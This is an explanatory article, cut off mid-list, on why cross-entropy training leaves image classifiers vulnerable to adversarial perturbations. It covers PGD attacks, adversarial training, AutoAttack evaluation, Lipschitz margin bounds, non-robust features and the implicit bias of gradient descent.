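# Why cross-entropy training does not make similar inputs give similar outputs, and what similarity objectives change

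## How image classifiers are trained and how small perturbations fool them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training sets step by step. Training usually adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, a number that falls as the network puts more probability on the correct label. Networks trained this way label ordinary photographs very accurately. But anyone who can inspect such a network can also compute a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice and makes the label wrong. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. One family of remedies adds a term to the training loss, called a similarity objective, that compares two or more inputs and is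 lower when the network gives close outputs for those that count as similar. Whether ordinary training lacks something that this term supplies depends on what the network computes and which outputs lower the loss.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. An image from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, usually has 150,528. Each number is a whole number from 0 to 255, and most programs divide it by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

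*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a small network that sorts grey 28×28 pictures of clothing into ten classes. The first layer slides 32 small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a 28×28 map. The network then sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which shrinks the maps to 14×14. Repeating these steps with 64 filters leaves 64 maps of 7×7, or 3,136 numbers in all. This vector is the image's representation, and the layers that compute it form the encoder. A final layer computes ten weighted sums of these numbers, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits. Larger classifiers have many more layers, but they also turn pixels into a representation and then into logits.

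Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of that label:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The Dive into Deep Learning textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* introduces classification with three classes: cat, chicken and dog. A picture of a cat might produce the logits 2, 0 and 1, respectively.

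| | Cat | Chicken | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit $z$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $e^z$ | 7.39 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The loss is $-\log 0.665$, about 0.41. If the picture had shown a dog, the same logits would have given a loss of 1.41. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this update thousands of times, each time on a small batch of images. If these updates raise the cat logit from 2 to 5 and leave the others unchanged, the cat's probability rises to 0.976 and the loss falls to 0.025.

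After training, engineers test the network on images outside the training set and take the class with the highest logit as its prediction. The share of correct predictions is the clean accuracy.

### Small changes that flip the label

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that the gradient calculation used to adjust a model's parameters to suit an image can also be used to adjust the image, with the parameters held fixed, to increase the loss.

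In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to show that small perturbations can fool deep networks. They chose a wrong label and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to the image that would produce it. This succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of examples, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, though the changes were hard to see even beside the originals. Biggio and colleagues published related attacks on machine learning systems the same year.

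In a comparison on handwritten digits, the direction of a change mattered more than its size. Changes crafted to fool the classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. Directions in which a small change causes an error are rare, so random sampling seldom finds them, but an optimiser finds them easily.

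Modern tests fix in advance how far the attacker may go. An adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is a perturbed image $x+\delta$ that the network assigns to some class other than $y$, where $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ determines how the perturbation's size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm, one of the two most common measures, is the largest change to any single pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 at the customary 8/255, so all 3,072 values in an image may change at once, each by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

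The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This lets an attacker shift every value by up to about 2.3 levels, or a single value by up to half its range. In both cases the budget is meant to be too small to change what the picture shows, so that the original label remains correct.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists a network with ordinary training that has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

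### How an attack searches

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow optimiser with a single step. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then raises each pixel value by the maximum allowed amount where the gradient is positive and lowers it by the same amount where the gradient is negative. This takes little compute, but it relies on the loss rising almost linearly up to that limit, which often isn't the case.

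Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and looks again after each one. (The name is confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. It descends the loss with its sign reversed.) With an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget to the original image $x^0$ to get a starting point.
2. Run the current image $x^t$ through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
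3. Move each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return any value that has gone over budget to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the step is 2, and one colour value in the original image is 100. It may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the loss rises with it, the next step takes it to 107 and the one after that to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. A nearly black value of 3 has less room, from 0 to 11.

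PGD climbs the loss in local steps, so it can stop at a minor peak. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended on many different peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks like theirs, but it failed for some later defences.

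### Training on the attack

The same paper turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst* loss within the budget small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice, training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the trainer's problem, the outer minimum. For each batch, PGD computes a perturbed copy of every image against the current network, and the update then lowers the loss on those copies, using the original labels. If the inner search were exact, a loss near zero would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could succeed. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies the update under conditions that real networks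 don't quite meet, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8 levels. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Networks trained on one-step attacks with large budgets learned to classify those attacks correctly but had no resistance to PGD, and networks that were too small assigned every image to the same class.

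### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

The resulting network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. The same network was tested each time, so the drop in accuracy came from a better search for perturbations that fool it.

Any attack that succeeds on an image proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists. The share of images still classified correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Computing the exact figure is infeasible for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that some images have no adversarial example, but this bound is often far below the true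 figure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence works only if no attack can get past it.

A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, and for years researchers tested their own defences with attacks they had tuned themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to standard PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss, which can leave the attack without a usable gradient.

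The cat picture shows how. Multiply all the logits by ten, so that they become 20, 0 and 10. The network's answer is the same for this image and for every other, so its true robustness has not changed at all. But the cat's probability is now 0.99995, and the gradient of the loss shrinks as that probability approaches one. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient would do no harm. Scale the logits far enough, however, and the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and then PGD has no direction to move in. (This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples remain.)

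Their replacement, the difference of logits ratio, divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the cat example, the ratio is $(2-1)/(2-0)$ before scaling and $(20-10)/(20-0)$ after it, which is one half both times. Scaling the logits therefore does not affect an attack that minimizes this ratio.

AutoAttack, the test that came out of this work, runs four attacks in sequence:

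- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a form of the logit ratio, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that reads only the network's output scores and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, giving each one only the images that the previous ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. The user has no settings to tune. One CIFAR-10 network still classified 79.67% of images correctly after the first attack, but only 40.22% after all four. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The Mądry network's robust accuracy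 fell only slightly, to 44.04%.

AutoAttack remains the standard test in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The public RobustBench leaderboard lists an AutoAttack score for every model, but ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that adds random noise to several resized copies of the image and combines predictions from many layers. AutoAttack put its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 61.8%, but attacks designed for this defence, which averaged out the noise and worked around the unusual way it combines predictions, reduced that to 10.9%. The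 sample was only 100 images, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of fifty points. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reported that AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of defences that add dummy classes as decoys, because the attack stops at any wrong label and the decoy is the easiest one to reach. High scores for a new kind of defence are therefore doubtful until someone has tested it with attacks designed for it.

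In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues observed that the usual explanations of why deep networks generalise depended on the assumption that a network would keep giving the correct class a high probability for images very close to a training image. A picture of a school bus does still show a school bus after a change too small to see. But the cross-entropy formula contains only one image and one label, so nothing in it requires the network to treat that image and a near copy alike.

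## What cross-entropy asks of a network and what it leaves open

The case against relying on cross-entropy for robustness is a short argument:

1. The loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training images.
2. A flexible network can give the same outputs at those images and still behave in very different ways between them.
3. So a low loss does not settle what the network does close to a training image.

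Step 1 follows from the formula, because training averages $-\log p_y$ over the training images and no others. Most training programs add randomly cropped, mirrored or recoloured copies, which makes the list of images longer. But random changes rarely move an image in the directions that an attacker's optimiser finds. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used a perturbation budget of 16/255 to attack a CIFAR-10 network that had trained on such copies. When they applied the same kinds of random change to the adversarial examples, 95% kept the wrong label.

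The best-known evidence for step 2, which is a claim about what networks can do, comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and kept the training settings the same. A network with 1.6 million parameters still fitted all the training labels, and its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, did not stop this network from fitting the random labels, although it did stop another network, AlexNet.

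The same paper proves that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ points that have $d$ coordinates each. Take a two-class task with 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers, and give each image a near copy with the wrong label. That makes 100,000 points, so some network with 203,072 parameters labels every original correctly and every copy wrongly. Ordinary training never sees the copies, so its loss can't tell this network from a sensible one. (Whether gradient descent would ever arrive at such a network is a separate matter, and the argument doesn't depend on it.)

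### Two functions with the same loss

The problem appears even with one-dimensional inputs and two training points, $x=-1$ labeled "minus" and $x=+1$ labeled "plus". Let $f(x)$ be the logit for plus minus the logit for minus, so the classifier predicts plus when $f(x)$ is positive. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1+e^{-f(x)})$ at the plus point and $\log(1+e^{f(x)})$ at the minus point.

Compare a straight line with a function that is flat, then very steep, then flat again:

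$$f_A(x) = 10x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} -10 & x \le 0.98 \\ 1000\,(x-0.99) & 0.98 < x < 1 \\ 10 & x \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

Both functions equal −10 at the minus point and 10 at the plus point, so both have a loss of $\log(1+e^{-10})$, or about 0.000045, at each point. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is also the same for both, so the loss at the training points does not favor either one.

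The line's predicted class changes at $x=0$, a shift of 1 from $x=1$. The steep function's predicted class changes at $x=0.99$, so a shift of just over 0.01 is enough. Clean accuracy may not reveal this difference, because both functions classify every test input correctly if all the inputs lie near −1 or at 1 and above.

### How far a prediction is safe

The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. At $x=1$ it is 1 for the line and 0.01 for the steep function. Computing the margin of a real network exactly is infeasible, because it requires finding the smallest change an attacker could make to alter the classification. But a bound on how steeply the outputs can change gives a distance within which the classification cannot change.

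That bound is the local Lipschitz constant. A function $g$ has local Lipschitz constant $L$ within radius $R$ of $x$ if

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{whenever } \|x-x'\|\le R.$$

Suppose the network assigns $x$ to class $c$, and let $g(x) = z_c(x) - z_j(x)$ be the gap between the logit of $c$ and the logit of some other class $j$. A perturbation $\delta$ can change the answer to $j$ only if it brings the gap down to zero or below. The gap must then fall by at least $g(x)$, and over a distance $\|\delta\|$ it can fall by at most $L\|\delta\|$. Hence

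$$g(x) \le L\,\|\delta\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\delta\| \ge \frac{g(x)}{L}.$$

No smaller perturbation can make the network predict class $j$. With more than two classes, the safe distance is the smallest such ratio over all the other classes, capped at $R$ because $L$ is valid only inside that radius. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved this bound in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* and showed that it is exact for linear classifiers.

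At $x=1$ the gap is 10 for both functions. The line has slope 10, so its safe distance is $10/10 = 1$. The steep function has slope 1000 next to that point, so its safe distance is $10/1000 = 0.01$. Both distances match the true margins.

| | Line $f_A$ | Steep function $f_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at each training point | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 10 | 1000 |
| Input margin at $x=1$ | 1 | 0.01 |
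| Input margin at $x=-1$ | 1 | 1.99 |
| Safe distance from the local bound at $x=-1$ | 1 | 1.98 |

The other training point shows why the constant should be local. Around $x=-1$ the steep function is flat for a distance of 1.98, and the local bound certifies that full distance. A bound based on the steepest slope anywhere on the line would certify only 0.01. Hein and Andriushchenko make the same point about image classifiers. An ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so a single slope for the whole input space describes only the transitions. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

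For images, the relevant slope also depends on the norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute sensitivities of the logit gap to each pixel value, because an attacker can change all of them at once. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives an image a logit gap of 10. For the prediction to be safe at 8/255, that sum must stay below about 319, an average of about 0.1 for each of the 3,072 values. In a linear classifier, the image would therefore have an adversarial example if each pixel value, changed alone from black to full brightness, could shift the gap by slightly more than 0.1.

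### Lowering the loss without moving the boundary

The margin bound is a ratio, and cross-entropy contains only its numerator. Hein and Andriushchenko rewrite the loss as

$$L(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k\ne y} e^{\,z_k(x) - z_y(x)}\Big),$$

which falls whenever the correct logit pulls further ahead of the others. The slope around $x$ does not appear. They therefore kept cross-entropy for the gap and added a separate penalty for the slope.

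Scaling is the simplest way to widen the gap. As Croce and Hein note, adding a constant to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, but multiplying the logits does not. If both functions in the example are doubled, the loss at each training point drops from 0.000045 to about 0.000000002. The slopes double along with the gaps, so the ratios stay the same and the margins are still 1 and 0.01. A network can do this by enlarging the weights of its last layer. Further scaling keeps lowering the loss, which approaches its minimum only as the outputs go to infinity. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) found that in the linear case the loss keeps falling long after every training point is classified correctly, while the direction of the boundary changes very slowly.

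Scaling also complicates comparisons of slope between real networks, since larger logits mean larger slopes at the same margin. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found something close to the two-function example on real images, with networks that fit the training labels almost perfectly but behaved very differently a short distance away. They trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture in several ways, then searched around each test image for the point within the budget where the output changed most per unit of distance. The average slope was 426 after ordinary training, which fitted 100% of the training labels, and 26 after adversarial training, which fitted 99.84%. Scale alone can't explain this, because robust accuracy under ten-step PGD also differed, at 0% after ordinary training and 43.5% after adversarial training.

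### Squared error leaves the same gap

Squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the outputs and fixed target values, also scores each training image separately, so the problem does not depend on cross-entropy's logarithm. With targets of −10 and 10, both functions in the example have a squared error of zero. Fixed targets remove the reward for scaling up the outputs, because an output of 20 now raises the loss, but they don't limit the slope between the points.

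In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with each loss.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.15% | 8.81% | 2.74% | 0% |
| Squared error | 95.04% | 30.53% | 4.10% | 0% |

Under PGD, networks trained with squared error look much more robust than those trained with cross-entropy. AutoAttack removes most of that advantage at a quarter of the usual budget and all of it at the full budget.

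Several researchers nevertheless blame cross-entropy itself. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue that the softmax makes the loss depend only on the relative values of the logits, so it constrains the representation only indirectly, and representations spread outwards as the loss falls. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) attributes poor margins to combining cross-entropy with gradient methods. In *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), a two-layer network trained with cross-entropy consistently had a much smaller margin than the same network trained on the same data with squared error. Hu and colleagues prove that, for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer and classes that do not touch, training with squared error keeps the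 boundary at least a fixed distance from the data.

These results are compatible with the argument, because they concern which of the many low-loss functions training picks. The choice of loss can influence this, but on real images its effect has been small compared with the effect of which images the loss is evaluated on. When Hu and colleagues applied cross-entropy to perturbed images, using adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0% to 41.88%. Adversarial training with squared error instead raised it to 44.76%. The argument should therefore cover every loss that scores clean images one at a time, with cross-entropy as the usual example.

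### Whether a smooth and accurate classifier exists

In the one-dimensional example, a better function exists because the two points are far apart, but images of different classes might be close together. If some photographs of cats were within 8/255 of photographs of dogs, no classifier could label both correctly and also give a constant answer within that distance of each. The task itself would then cause the fragility, and a penalty for treating neighbours differently would only reduce accuracy.

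Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from every image in four standard collections to the nearest training image with a different label. The collections include MNIST, which contains handwritten digits; SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers; and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

| Collection | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual budget |
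|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |

Two images can be perturbed into the same picture only if the distance between them is at most twice the perturbation budget, and every measured distance is larger than that. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. These three were duplicates with conflicting labels or mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images.

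They then proved that separation of this kind is enough. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i),$$

where the distance runs to the nearest member of the class, and choose the class with the *smallest* value. Moving $x$ by some amount changes its distance to any class by at most that amount, so each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. At an image of class $y$, the value $f_y$ is 0 and all the others are at least 2. After a move shorter than $r$, $f_y$ is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the answer hasn't changed. With the two training points at −1 and +1, this recipe puts the boundary at 0, exactly where the line $10x$ has it.

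The theorem requires the separation to hold for every possible image, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any closer pairs are too rare to have appeared in the test sets. That argument seems fair for these benchmarks, but it is much weaker for messier tasks, where the classes may overlap.

A harder problem is that a robust classifier can exist even when no one can learn it from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task where this happens. Each input has many coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them, in effect a lookup table. One extra coordinate contains the label directly, but at a tiny magnitude. A classifier that reads only the sign of this coordinate is always right on clean inputs, but an attacker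 can erase the coordinate with a tiny change to the input. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it has to use the lookup table. For 1,024 training examples, the construction uses 16 large coordinates, which have 65,536 possible combinations, so the examples cover at most one in 64. Once the tiny coordinate is erased, any learned classifier can only guess on the rest, and its robust accuracy averages below 51%.

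This limits what an added loss term could achieve. A similarity objective would discourage the network from using the tiny coordinate, but the network would still have no way to fill in the table. A milder form of the same difficulty appears with real images. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images but 43.5% on test images. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose design caps the Lipschitz constant at 1, and these too could fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly without doing nearly as well on the test set. Each doubling of the training data raised the share of test images with provably robust predictions by about five percentage points. Separation therefore supports the claim that cross-entropy leaves room for a better function, but adding a similarity objective may not be enough to find it.

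### When the labels reward fragile patterns

On the view described so far, the loss does not determine how a network behaves near a training image. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares such a network to a hastily written program that passes its tests but has bugs in the cases they don't cover. The essay also notes a problem with this view, which is that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, while separately written programs would be unlikely to share the same bugs.

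Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the labels themselves reward much of the fragile behaviour. They call any function $f$ from images to numbers a feature. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

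A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Cross-entropy does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, and it may favour the non-robust ones. Suppose the visible shape of an animal agrees with the label in 90% of images, and a faint texture agrees in 99%. The lowest average loss a network can reach is 0.325 using shape alone and 0.056 using texture alone.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, they picked a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image. They used PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to perturb the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it with the target. A photograph of a dog, with changes too faint to notice, might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks wrongly labelled throughout. They trained a fresh network on it and tested the network on the unaltered test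 images with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the perturbed images can contain a little visible information about the new label, so fixed targets are a stricter test. With fixed targets, every dog has the same wrong label, and a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify nearly every test image. The 43.7% accuracy must come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

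Prach and Lampert found such patterns with a much simpler method. They removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified about 85% of test images correctly.

This objection changes the argument the most. Where fragile patterns help on clean images, cross-entropy rewards the steep function over the line. A similarity objective then has to work against cross-entropy as well as supply what it omits, so we should expect some loss of clean accuracy. The data matter as much as the loss. Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set gave a robust accuracy of 21.85% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.90% for adversarial training.

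They did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many do. They trained four more networks of the same design as the one under attack, each from different random starting parameters. A perturbation that uses a pattern in the data should also move the outputs of those four networks, while one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network should barely move them. Crawford and colleagues counted an attack as a quirk if it moved the four networks' combined output by less than 5% of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. By that measure, 51.4% of successful attacks at 1/255 were quirks, but only 0.1% at 8/255. PGD tends to find shared patterns first, so the second figure does not prove that quirks are absent at that distance. Networks trained on perturbations designed to be quirks scored 11.3% and 7.8% on the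 original test set, which is about chance.

Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low under small changes to the network's *parameters*. It removed mainly the quirks. At 1/255, the share of quirks fell from 51.4% to 9.2%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 8/255, where nearly all the successful attacks used shared patterns, robust accuracy stayed below 1%.

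## Why gradient descent tends to reach a fragile solution

The straight line and the steep function in the one-dimensional example have the same training loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one a trained network will resemble. Gradient descent starts from small random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, and it reaches some of the functions that fit the labels much more readily than others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias because no term in the loss specifies it.

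For a linear classifier the bias is helpful. Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, the labels are $y=\pm1$, and some choice of $w$ labels every training point correctly. Soudry and colleagues proved that as gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy loss, the direction of $w$ approaches the solution of

$$\min_w \tfrac12\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

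The distance from $x_i$ to the boundary is $y_i(w\cdot x_i)/\|w\|$, so the smallest $w$ that meets the constraints gives the largest distance. Training reaches the widest possible input margin, although the loss contains no margin term.

### A large margin in the wrong space

Networks with two layers follow a similar rule, but the outcome is different. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study networks of the form

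$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

Each term is a neuron. It computes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant $b_j$, replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies what remains by $v_j$. The training method is gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is either the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, or the similar exponential loss. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show where this training leads once the network has fitted all the labels. The direction of the full parameter vector $\theta$ approaches a solution of

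$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

or, strictly, a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution. This looks like the linear problem, but a small $\theta$ no longer implies a large input margin.

A small example with $d$ training points in $d$ dimensions shows why. Point $i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero everywhere else. Half the points are labeled plus and half are labeled minus. The two networks below each have one neuron per point and output exactly 1 on every plus point and −1 on every minus point.

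| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron $i$ | $2x_i/d$ | $x_i/d$ |
| Constant $b_i$ | −1 | 0 |
| Neuron's sum at its own point | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron's sum at any other point | −1 | 0 |
| Squared parameter size per neuron | $2+4/d$ | $1+1/d$ |
| ℓ2 perturbation that can flip a point | at least $\sqrt d/2$ | $2\sqrt2$ |

Thresholds keep all the neurons that belong to other points well below zero, so a small change to the input cannot switch them on. Without thresholds, those neurons are exactly at zero, and any push in the right direction switches them on. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with $d=3072$, an attacker can add about 0.07 to each of the 1,536 coordinates that belong to minus points. Each minus neuron then contributes $-4/d$, and together they lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2.8, while the network with thresholds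 withstands any perturbation shorter than 27.7. The fragile network is still the better solution to the minimisation problem because its squared parameter size is about half as large.

The general theorem covers any training set of $m$ nearly orthogonal points of length $\sqrt d$, provided that neither label is rare. For any such set, there is a network that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ on every training point. But in every network that meets the first-order conditions, an attacker can flip all the training points with a single vector of length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, by subtracting it from the plus points and adding it to the minus points. The vector depends only on the training data, so it works against every such network, whatever its width or starting parameters. In this setting, this explains why an adversarial example made for one network also fools others, which the comparison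 with buggy programs could not explain.

The theorem assumes fewer training points than dimensions, but experiments suggest that the effect also occurs with more points. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ up to 1,000 and as many as $d^{1.5}$ points. At least 92% of the points ended up at or close to the smallest output margin, and one small perturbation flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

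In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) consider data in $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. They prove that gradient flow approaches solutions that classify new points from these clusters accurately, so its implicit bias prevents harmful overfitting even in very large networks. But they also prove that a single perturbation vector, with length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, changes the predicted class of nearly all new points. A network with one neuron per cluster classifies the same data correctly and withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

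Unlike in the lookup-table task of Prach and Lampert, the training data here contain enough information for a robust classifier. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training point gives a classifier that resists perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, but gradient flow on a two-layer network does not reach a robust classifier from the same data.

### How neurons come to average the clusters

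These proofs describe where training ends after unlimited time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, follow ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps and identify what the neurons learn. The process runs as follows:

1. Each data point comes from one of $k$ clusters, chosen at random. The centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are exactly at right angles, and every coordinate has added Gaussian noise with variance 1. Each cluster belongs to the plus class or the minus class.
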